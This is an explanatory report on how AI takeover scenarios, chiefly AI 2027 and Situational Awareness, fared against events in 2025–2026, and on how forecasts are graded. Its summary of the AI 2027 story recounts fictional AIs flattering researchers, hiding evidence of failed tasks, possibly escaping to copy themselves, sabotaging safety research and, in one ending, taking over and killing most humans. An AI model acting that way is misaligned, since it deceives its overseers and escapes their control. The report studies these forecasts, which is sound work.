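# How AI takeover scenarios' predictions for 2025 and 2026 have turned out

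## What did the scenarios say would happen in 2025 and 2026?

A scenario forecast is a dated story of one possible future, which its writers try to make plausible in detail, rather than a set of probabilities. Since 2024, several writers have published scenarios about how artificial intelligence might escape human control. They included years and figures in the early chapters, so readers can now compare those chapters with events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025, is the most detailed of these scenarios.

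Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

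A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. For example, given "Pleased to meet", it outputs "you". Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Training adjusts numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, and runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single additions and multiplications). Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

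### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Lifland recalled in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean wrote the supporting forecasts on computing power and security. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

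They tried to keep the large points, such as timing and government involvement, at what they thought most likely, but filled in specifics that they knew were individually improbable. Lifland explained that a story that always picks the likeliest event for each month would be too uneventful. It would never include a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month, even though the chance of that event happening at least once over 24 months is about 52%. Lifland put the chance of AIs having the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

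The story splits into two endings in 2027. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes to continue despite signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and the AI comes to run nearly everything and kills almost all humans in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its later systems do what their developers intended.

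### Most likely year and median

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster's median, by contrast, is the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI and median year can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability is 25% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029.

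Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when work on AI 2027 began. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which also corrects newspaper reports, including the Guardian's, that had implied the team was sure of 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admitted that moving the whole story back a year "would be annoying" and suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

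The authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, training methods and benchmark scores to predict 2025 and 2026. They called these predictions "substantially more grounded than what follows". From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up their own development. The authors thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than described.

### The story from mid-2025 to the end of 2026

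In the scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, checking with the user before they buy anything. The assistants struggle to find wide use. Agents in general are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents are further along. They take instructions through workplace chat programs and sometimes save hours or even days of work. Research agents search the internet for half an hour to answer one question. The scenario gave figures for two benchmarks: OSWorld, a set of basic computer tasks on which OpenAI's Operator agent scored 38% at the time and a typical skilled non-expert 70%, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix.

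In AI 2027, the leading American company is building the world's largest data centres by late 2025. The scenario calls it OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm, and places its rivals 3–9 months behind. OpenBrain's public model is Agent-0, but internally it has a successor, Agent-1, built mainly to speed up AI research. Agent-1 is also a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons, though OpenBrain assures the government that it will refuse. It flatters researchers, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed a task. AI 2027 also predicts that ordinary use will bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote limits this prediction to behaviour that the user did not provoke.

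The central claim in *AI 2027* for early 2026 is that OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster with AI than it would without. This means that one week of research with AI yields as much as 1.5 weeks without it, counting the time that experiments take to run as well as the thinking and coding. This report uses "software R&D uplift" to mean how many times faster algorithms improve because AI helps the researchers, so the claimed uplift is 1.5. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because *AI 2027* attributes about half of it to better algorithms and the other half to growing computing power. If computing power grows as before, an uplift of 1.5 makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast as it would have been.

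By then competitors have matched Agent-0, one of them with an open-weights model, which anyone can download. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which solves well-specified coding problems very fast but fails at simple long tasks, such as finishing a video game it has not played before. AI 2027 gives its scores on two more benchmarks: Cybench, which tests hacking, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. OpenBrain's security is at level 2 on a RAND Corporation scale, which means it protects only against low-priority attacks from capable groups. Levels 4 and 5 cover attacks by states.

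The mid-2026 chapter moves to China, where the leadership commits to AI and begins to nationalise the research. Companies start sharing what they know, and the best researchers gradually merge into a collective under DeepCent, a fictional company that leads Chinese AI. A new development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant is to house DeepCent's data centre, and over 80% of China's new AI chips go there. In the footnotes, a little over half of the computing power China adds in a year comes from Huawei, 30% from smuggling and the rest from legal imports. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights and debate whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. By this point OpenBrain has reached RAND's security level 3, which should stop insiders and top criminal gangs.

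In late 2026 OpenBrain releases a much cheaper model, Agent-1-mini, and AI begins to take some jobs while creating others. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, but people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. Protesters march in Washington. In the PDF edition, the Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain directly, whereas in the web version it scales up such contracts.

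### The figures

Many of the measurable predictions are about computing power and money. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. He expected the leading company's supply to grow faster, by a factor of 3.4 a year, because its share of the total would also rise. He counted chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023–24.

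The scenario's summary box puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives $55 billion in annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The two figures are compatible, because a company whose annualised revenue climbs steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion over twelve months takes in about $33 billion in that time. Dean separately forecasts a higher $45 billion for the year, with revenue running at $50 billion a year by December.

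The table also gives a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. This number comes from a typical run of the authors' April 2025 forecasting model. The graph they first posted on the website contained an error and showed a steeper curve.

| Date | Claim | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents' score on OSWorld | 65% |
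| Mid-2025 | Agents' score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% |
| June 2025 | Leading company's valuation (AI Futures Project) | $500 billion |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's data centres | 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 2 GW, $100 billion spent |
| Late 2025 | Training compute of Agent-0 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| End of 2025 | OpenBrain's annualised revenue (AI Futures Project) | $18 billion |
| During 2025 | AI companies' revenues | Triple |
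| During 2025 | Annual spending on data centres | Doubles to $400 billion |
| During 2025 | AI power demand added in the US | Over 5 GW |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's valuation | $1 trillion |
| Early 2026 | Training compute of Agent-1 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1's score on OSWorld | 80% |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1's score on Cybench | 85%, level with a top professional team on four-hour tasks |
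| Early 2026 | Agent-1's score on RE-Bench | 1.3, level with top experts given eight hours |
| Early 2026 | Software R&D uplift | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China's AI computing power | 3 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the world's |
| Mid-2026 | Share of China's computing power working for DeepCent's collective | Almost 50% |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain | About six months |
| Late 2026 | Cost of Agent-1-mini | One tenth of Agent-1's |
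| Late 2026 | Anti-AI protest in Washington | 10,000 people |
| During 2026 | Rise in the stock market | 30% |
| 2026 | OpenBrain's revenue and computing costs | $35 billion and $40 billion |
| 2026 | OpenBrain's peak power | 6 GW |
| 2026 | AI's peak power worldwide | 38 GW, of which 33 GW in the US |
| End of 2026 | OpenBrain's annualised revenue and valuation (AI Futures Project) | $55 billion and $2.5 trillion |
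| End of 2026 | Software R&D uplift (AI Futures Project) | 1.9 |
| End of 2026 | Time horizon for coding at 80% success (AI Futures Project) | About three working weeks |

### January to March 2027

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2 almost continuously, with new weights every day. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and it triples the speed of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that it might be able to escape the company and copy itself onto other servers, though they cannot tell whether it would try. OpenBrain does not release it publicly. In February Chinese spies steal its weights from about 25 servers in under two hours, and the US president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. In March, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 doing research, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an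 AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, an estimated equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress rises only to four times its normal speed, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

None of the predictions due by the end of 2026 is of a takeover. Until then, the AIs in the story are products that a company builds, sells and largely controls, and their worst conduct is flattery and some concealment in staged tests. The AIs kill people only in the race ending, in 2030. Lifland explains the delay by saying that the AIs are in no rush and first make sure they could survive without people.

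### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. It is the other forecast of this kind that outsiders have graded claim by claim, and it is more an argument from trend lines than a story. Aschenbrenner projected "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. He expected each to multiply effective compute by roughly 3.2 a year (half an order of magnitude), for a combined factor of about ten. His rate for computing power is close to the 3.4 that Dean later used for the leading company.

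From those trends, he predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He roughly projected AI revenue of about $100 billion a year around the same time, with investment rising towards a trillion dollars. He called AGI by 2027, meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, "strikingly plausible". He expected the US government to start a formal AGI project in 2027 or 2028, and he expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, between 2027 and 2029. He thought superintelligence would give whoever held it a decisive advantage by the 2030s. These predictions include fewer figures than those in *AI 2027*, and most of them are for later dates.

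The two forecasts also differ on open models. Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fade as American companies kept their best algorithms secret, which he thought would give the United States a lasting lead. In *AI 2027*, an open-weights model catches up with OpenBrain's public model by early 2026.

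## How can a vague, conditional or mistimed prediction be graded?

Many claims in *AI 2027* have no number attached, and those with numbers can come true late, early or on a benchmark that researchers have since replaced. The AI Futures Project therefore grades the scenario mainly by how fast events are moving along its timeline. It describes its method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it or going somewhere else entirely. If they are following it, the project estimates their relative speed, called the pace multiplier, and adjusts later forecasts to match. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.65 means they are moving 65% as fast as in the scenario.

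### The pace multiplier

A grader takes the latest value of some quantity, finds the date on which the scenario had that value, and divides the scenario time elapsed by the real time elapsed. Both periods start at publication:

pace multiplier = scenario time to reach the value ÷ real time to reach the value

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so counting in whole months, its valuation grew a third as fast as predicted. Lifland, a co-author, later put the figure at 44%. Both figures are possible because the scenario gives a month but no day. Counting from 3 April to 1 October, the valuation grew 33% as fast as predicted if the scenario's date is 1 June, and 49% as fast if it is 30 June.

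If a quantity has not reached its predicted value, the grader has to estimate when the scenario would have reached the actual value. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score its authors counted was 74.5%. If the predicted rise is a straight line, the scenario reaches 74.5% about a fifth of the way through the period, so actual progress was roughly 0.2 times as fast as predicted. This method works only for things that rise gradually. The theft of a model or a merger of companies has no halfway value, so the authors judge such claims qualitatively.

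In the first months after publication, small disagreements about dates change the pace multiplier a lot. *Checking in on AI-2027*, posted in October 2025, found that the mid-2025 benchmark predictions had more or less come true a month behind schedule, "weeks, not months" late. A commenter replied that the predictions had looked only about four months ahead, so a month's delay meant they had taken 20–25% longer than predicted, and that the eventual overrun might be 40–50% because the scores were still slightly short. The post's author accepted the 25% figure. Taking five months instead of four gives a multiplier of 0.8, even though the delay is only a few weeks. The two also disagreed about whether "August" meant the end of the month or the month in general, which changed the delay by a couple of weeks.

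A grade can depend on which version of a scenario's forecast is used. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, publishes time horizons for coding tasks, which are the lengths of task that models can complete at a given success rate. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared METR's horizons at 80% success with a typical run of its own April 2025 forecasting model and found that progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted. The same data gave a pace of only 0.66 times the prediction when compared with the steeper curve that the project had first published by mistake.

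AI 2027 was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so they did not expect a pace of 1 either. Measured to the middle of each year, AGI arrives about 27 months after publication in the scenario, about 39 months at lead author Kokotajlo's median of 2028, and about 75 months at Lifland's median of 2031. Those medians correspond to average paces of roughly 0.7 and 0.36. A grade of 0.65 is therefore behind the scenario but close to Kokotajlo's median, assuming that the delay is spread evenly over the years. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that such a gap is to be expected whenever a story gives every step its most likely duration, because a step can finish only a little early but can overrun by a lot.

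### How averaging changes the score

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project had multipliers for 15 predictions, with a cutoff at the end of 2025. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The project preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Its headline figure was roughly 65%.

The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly growing on schedule. The authors gave it less weight as a sign of progress because most of their uncertainty about AGI concerns how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI, and they can track capability directly.

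That reasoning suits the question they were asking. The item-by-item mean of 0.75 is well above the pace of the eight predictions that weren't about computing. Those eight must have averaged about 0.53 if the seven computing predictions averaged 1.0, or about 0.62 if the seven averaged 0.9. The seven also overlap, since a company that buys more chips spends more money and uses more electricity, so an item-by-item mean counts much the same forecast several times.

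Averaging by category also distorts the result. Software R&D uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on algorithms, had a single estimate, 17%, which counted as much as all seven computing predictions together. With five categories averaging 0.62, for example, leaving out uplift would raise the mean to 0.73. The choice of weights also depends on the purpose. When the aim is to judge forecasting skill rather than how soon AGI will arrive, a correct prediction about chips is as good a test as any other.

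For its August 2026 update, which put the pace at roughly 70–90%, the AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from its list. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for models that companies use internally. The rise in the estimated pace since February therefore reflects these changes in method as well as events.

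### Easy claims, vague words and replaced tests

Some of the scenario's statements about late 2025 were already true in April 2025. One passage describes a written specification for how OpenBrain's models should behave, and real companies already had such documents. The authors noted in February 2026 that the passage remained true but that "as predictions go, this was an easy one." A grader who counts correct sentences gives such a claim the same credit as a bold one. The grader can remove that credit by comparing each forecast with what someone who expected no change would have predicted.

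Other claims have no threshold. *AI 2027* predicted that personal-assistant agents would "struggle to get widespread usage", and its authors judged that they had struggled. But neither the scenario nor the grading gives a number of users that would count as widespread. To measure such a claim, a grader has to replace the loose wording with a measurable question, called an operationalisation. One grader might choose ten million weekly users and another a tenth of all office workers, and the same facts could meet one threshold but not the other.

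The rest of a scenario can sometimes clarify a vague word. AI 2027 says that companies "frequently" update their models by late 2025, and its authors counted this as correct. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's grading took the word to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given the prediction only a B or B−. The authors replied that continual training begins in early 2027 in the story, so they could not have meant it for 2025. They also gave credit for the spirit of a prediction about coding agents, which did work more autonomously, although the authors did not think many people were instructing them through Slack or Teams as the scenario had described.

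A grader can limit their freedom to interpret a vague prediction by deciding in advance whose reading counts. The two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, interprets ambiguous claims as a careful reader in 2024 would have. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

Even a precise prediction is harder to grade when the test changes. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, but OSWorld's developers later fixed bugs in it and released a new version, OSWorld-Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* treated the two versions as interchangeable because skilled humans score about 70% on both. However, Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 28% on the old version to 36% on the new one, while the score of OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

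By the end of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on the new version, three points below the predicted level. The predicted rise was 27 points, from Operator's 38% to 65%. Sonnet 4.5 comfortably beat that if the rise is measured from Operator's score on the new version (31 points), but narrowly missed it if measured from Sonnet 3.7's (26 points). On 3 October, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70%, which exceeded the predicted level and the predicted rise from either starting point, though late.

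A model can have two scores on the same benchmark. The AI Futures Project credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas *Checking in on AI-2027* credited it with 80%, a result obtained by running several attempts in parallel and choosing the best. *AI 2027* had not specified whether such results would count. The post's author argued that they should, because benchmarks measure capability, not cost. A critic objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts it had used, and that the internal scoring model used to choose the best attempt might not work on other software.

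The choice of measure matters even more for time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how well AI completes real work inside OpenAI and Google instead of benchmark results. At 80% success, the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. This was in November 2026, nine months after the AI Futures Project had found the same prediction on schedule. Most of that reversal comes from the change of measure. *AI 2027* based its forecast on benchmark horizons, so Naam's comparison tests the forecast less well than it tests whether benchmark horizons describe real work.

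The measure chosen to grade a prediction can also miss what the forecaster meant. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum copy of the August 2026 grading, used one survey question to grade public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, and this prediction had the largest error. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong question, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey showed no change. A reader disagreed in the comments, and thought that the prediction was wrong in spirit as well and that the authors' impression came from mixing with people who already cared about AI.

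The authors conceded that, without other evidence, people should trust the chosen measure over the forecasters' impressions. They suggested checking other measures, such as the number of members of Congress who talk about catastrophic risks from AI. That is reasonable as long as nobody picks the new measure because it gives a better result. Both sides agreed that public awareness does not make AI more or less capable, so it belongs in a grade of the scenario but not in an estimate of how fast AI is advancing.

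The prediction that ordinary use would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 made an exception for behaviour that users provoked. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts and partly on its own. The forecasters listed this as a potential counterexample but didn't decide whether it was one. They could fairly rely on the exception because they had published it in advance, but they had written it for cases with a single clear cause. Claims about a model's underlying goals are even harder to grade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned (that it had the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

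### Early events and unmet conditions

An event that comes early scores above 1 on the pace multiplier, so it can offset a late one when scores are averaged. Lifland said that the 80% for money in the February grading was the average of revenue and valuation. Valuation scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. The average doesn't show that one was early and the other late. A forecast with half its predictions at 0.5 and half at 1.5 would average exactly 1, with every date wrong. The multiplier estimates how fast events are moving, but a grader also needs the size of the individual errors to judge the forecast's accuracy.

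Some predictions depend on an earlier event in the story. For example, the predicted share of China's computing power working for DeepCent's collective depends on Chinese companies having merged their research. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that the merger had probably not happened. If so, there is no collective to measure. People who bet on conditional events usually cancel the bet if the condition fails. Graders can similarly mark the merger wrong and leave out whatever depended on it, so that they don't count a single error many times. The AI Futures Project did leave DeepCent's computing power ungraded, but the reason it gave was a lack of data.

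A predicted figure can also turn out to be right even though its predicted cause did not happen. In the scenario, the merged Chinese effort is about six months behind OpenBrain. The authors called this "basically right" although there had been no merger. They gave the same verdict in two versions of their August update, although the gap was about seven months in one and about four in the other, the forum copy.

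No real company corresponds exactly to OpenBrain. The February grading used OpenAI for revenue and valuation. It also found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain's rivals 3–9 months behind. A reader responded that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different ones were ahead in different areas, and asked which company was meant. Choosing whichever company is ahead on each measure makes the scenario look more accurate than comparing it with any single firm throughout.

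Since August 2026, the authors have explicitly made their forecast dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed development and a predicted event did not happen by its date, the miss would not count against the forecast.

Graders also have to decide how to count predictions that are not due yet. Of 53 predictions, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. It reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61% if the 9 not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the 13 emerging ones are excluded too.

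### The dispute over 17%

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, questioned the 65% figure in spring 2026, arguing that it mainly reflected things with no direct connection to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He thought software R&D uplift was the most important part of the forecast because it is about AI speeding up its own development. By the forecasters' estimate, he wrote, uplift was "only 17% of what they'd predicted".

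Kokotajlo replied that the authors were being harsh on themselves. They had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year. He said uplift had grown at a similar rate to what they expected, but from a lower level, which he considered very different from progress being 17% as fast as expected.

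Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure was an educated guess. He also corrected Newman's arithmetic. The 17% was a pace, not a share of the predicted uplift, and the authors had calculated it by comparing their latest estimate of uplift with their unrevised starting point. Lifland's comment described progress as "17% slower" than predicted, but he presumably meant 17% as fast, because he had just called the number low and 17% slower would be a pace of 0.83. Newman added two corrections to his article and said he should have contacted the authors before publishing.

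A revised starting point can produce such a score even when the predicted increase was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters believe uplift is 1.2 at publication and predict that it will rise steadily to 1.44 after a year. A year later, new evidence convinces them that it was really 1.0 at publication and is now 1.24. Uplift has risen by 0.24, as they predicted, but their original line reached 1.24 after only two months, so the score is two divided by twelve, or 0.17.

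| Months since publication | Original forecast | Revised estimate | Month in which the forecast had that value | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 14 | 0.58 |
| 36 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 26 | 0.72 |

In this example, uplift rises at the predicted speed but stays ten months behind the forecast. Yet the multiplier climbs from 0.17 to 0.72, which looks like an acceleration. The multiplier works well when events start where the forecast did and then move more slowly, but it is misleading when the forecast started in the wrong place.

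Newman misread the number, then, but he was right that uplift was well below the forecast. Researchers whose work goes 1.24 times as fast get less help from AI than was forecast, whatever the reason for the error. The forecasters accepted this in August 2026, writing that the revision reflects a real way in which events are behind schedule, though it makes "pace" a less natural description. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a new measure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and reached the opposite verdict. From METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making AI progress, and how much of that was due to AI, they concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers overall progress at one company, so it does not regrade the same quantity.

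Kokotajlo also pointed out that one of Newman's criticisms, that AI propaganda was less effective than feared, was about Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and not *AI 2027*.

### Fixed deadlines

The simplest alternative to measuring pace is setting a deadline. Each annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the authors leave the wording as it was, give each prediction one of three grades (hit, partial or miss) and briefly explain why. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a condition, such as the right event at the wrong size or the right trend at a different company. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the reports count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% counting only hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. Half credit makes a bigger difference for the ten predictions made in 2025,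 raising the score from 20% to 45%.

Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. The report marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction would score about 0.25 on the pace multiplier, because it allowed one year for a change that took four. The report defends the stricter rule of counting late outcomes as misses on the ground that a forecast must be capable of being wrong about timing.

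The pace multiplier can fairly be criticized for giving an event a score above zero however late it is. The AI Futures Project's method includes a check for events "veering off in a different direction", but it has no rule for when a delay makes a forecast wrong. Judged by strict deadlines, *AI 2027*'s valuation and SWE-bench predictions for mid-2025 were wrong, and its revenue prediction for the end of 2025 was right.

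But grading a prediction only by whether it met its deadline ignores how far off it was. *How Did Leopold Do?* (2026) called AI revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter thought being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially since it was not yet April, and the grader softened the wording. If revenue triples every year, it grows from $60 billion to $100 billion in about five and a half months.

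A prediction with a deadline can still be vague. For example, one of the State of AI Report's successful predictions was that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position.

A record of correct predictions is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult they were to make, which other people's forecasts can help show. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* was therefore not alone in predicting too high a score on that benchmark.

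### Why a story cannot have a Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities can grade their predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

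A scenario has no probabilities to put into this formula. Treating every sentence as 100% certain would give each miss the worst possible score of 1, even if its authors thought the claim unlikely. As Lifland told AXRP, vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, and the more details a story has, the more of them should turn out wrong. If a scenario made 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, there would be about a 1% chance that all were true, and the expected number of misses would be four. Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether four misses is a good or bad result.

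In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, which implies a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast. If they turn out slower, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. But it is a single forecast about the whole path, and one result is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

In each of five areas, including game play, video and mathematics, *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, for a Brier score of 0.16. The author still had to interpret the wording when checking progress in August. One of the easier tasks, for example, was to match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly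 hard game.

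## Who has graded the scenarios, and what scores did they give?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have graded *AI 2027* twice. In their latest full grading, from August 2026, they judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Other people have published three more scorecards. A reader posted the first in October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum for AI risk and forecasting. In April 2026 the owner of a website that tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions reported the results so far, and FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the story with the news. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff co-wrote the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*.

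| Scorecard | Date | What it covers | Result | Grader's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Checking in on AI-2027* | October 2025 | Two benchmark scores and some unquantified claims | About a month late | A reader whom the scenario had alarmed |
| AI Futures Project | 12 February 2026 | 15 figures, plus the text of the 2025 chapters | About 65% of the predicted pace; most unquantified claims on track | Wrote the scenario |
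| Independent tracker | April 2026 | 53 predictions | 27 confirmed, ahead or on track | Runs the website; no link to the authors |
| FutureSearch | April 2026 | Selected passages | Many close parallels; no score | Helped with one forecast, but had expected slower progress |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | 16 August 2026 | A revised list of figures, plus the chapters for early and mid-2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace | Wrote the scenario |

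No newer full scorecard seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues checked only how much AI itself was speeding up AI progress, and found it five months ahead of the scenario.

### The authors' two gradings

In February the AI Futures Project calculated a pace for 15 figures and also reviewed the 2025 chapters passage by passage. It gave the unquantified passages short written verdicts instead of scores, so the verdict that most of these claims were on track is its opinion of its own work. It thought the story was right about personal assistants and "fairly accurate" about coding and research agents. It also judged that models' ability to help make biological weapons was on track, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models into a higher risk category. One clear difference was that the race between American companies was closer than in the story.

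The authors published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes, which makes the figures easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The authors guessed that no company had yet done a run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025, but they were very unsure. SWE-bench scores, OpenAI's valuation and software R&D uplift were behind the predictions.

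The authors had an obvious interest in a good grade. But they also used the grade to adjust their own forecasts, which they had pushed back during 2025, and a pace of 65% fitted those later dates.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Lifland wrote in the spring that company valuations, whose pace he had put at 44% in February, were now close to the $1 trillion the scenario gives for that time. If revenue had stayed at its February pace of about 116%, the rise in valuations alone would have raised the average for money from 80% to about 108%.

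The authors also changed the list of predictions. Dropping some benchmark scores, including one of the slowest items, raised the average, but they also dropped computing predictions that were mostly on schedule, which tends to lower it. It is therefore unclear whether the new list made the score higher or lower.

The rise looks smaller if both gradings include every method of averaging. The headline figure went from 65% to 70–90%, but the averaging methods tried in February gave results from 58% to 84%. Between those two ranges, the low end rose by 12 points and the high end by six. The authors did not publish this comparison. Kokotajlo used 75% as his single figure in August.

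*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the story's early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, "very on-point", but the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss". China had apparently not centralised its AI research, and the leading American companies did not yet have the level of security that the story gives OpenBrain.

### Scorecards by other people

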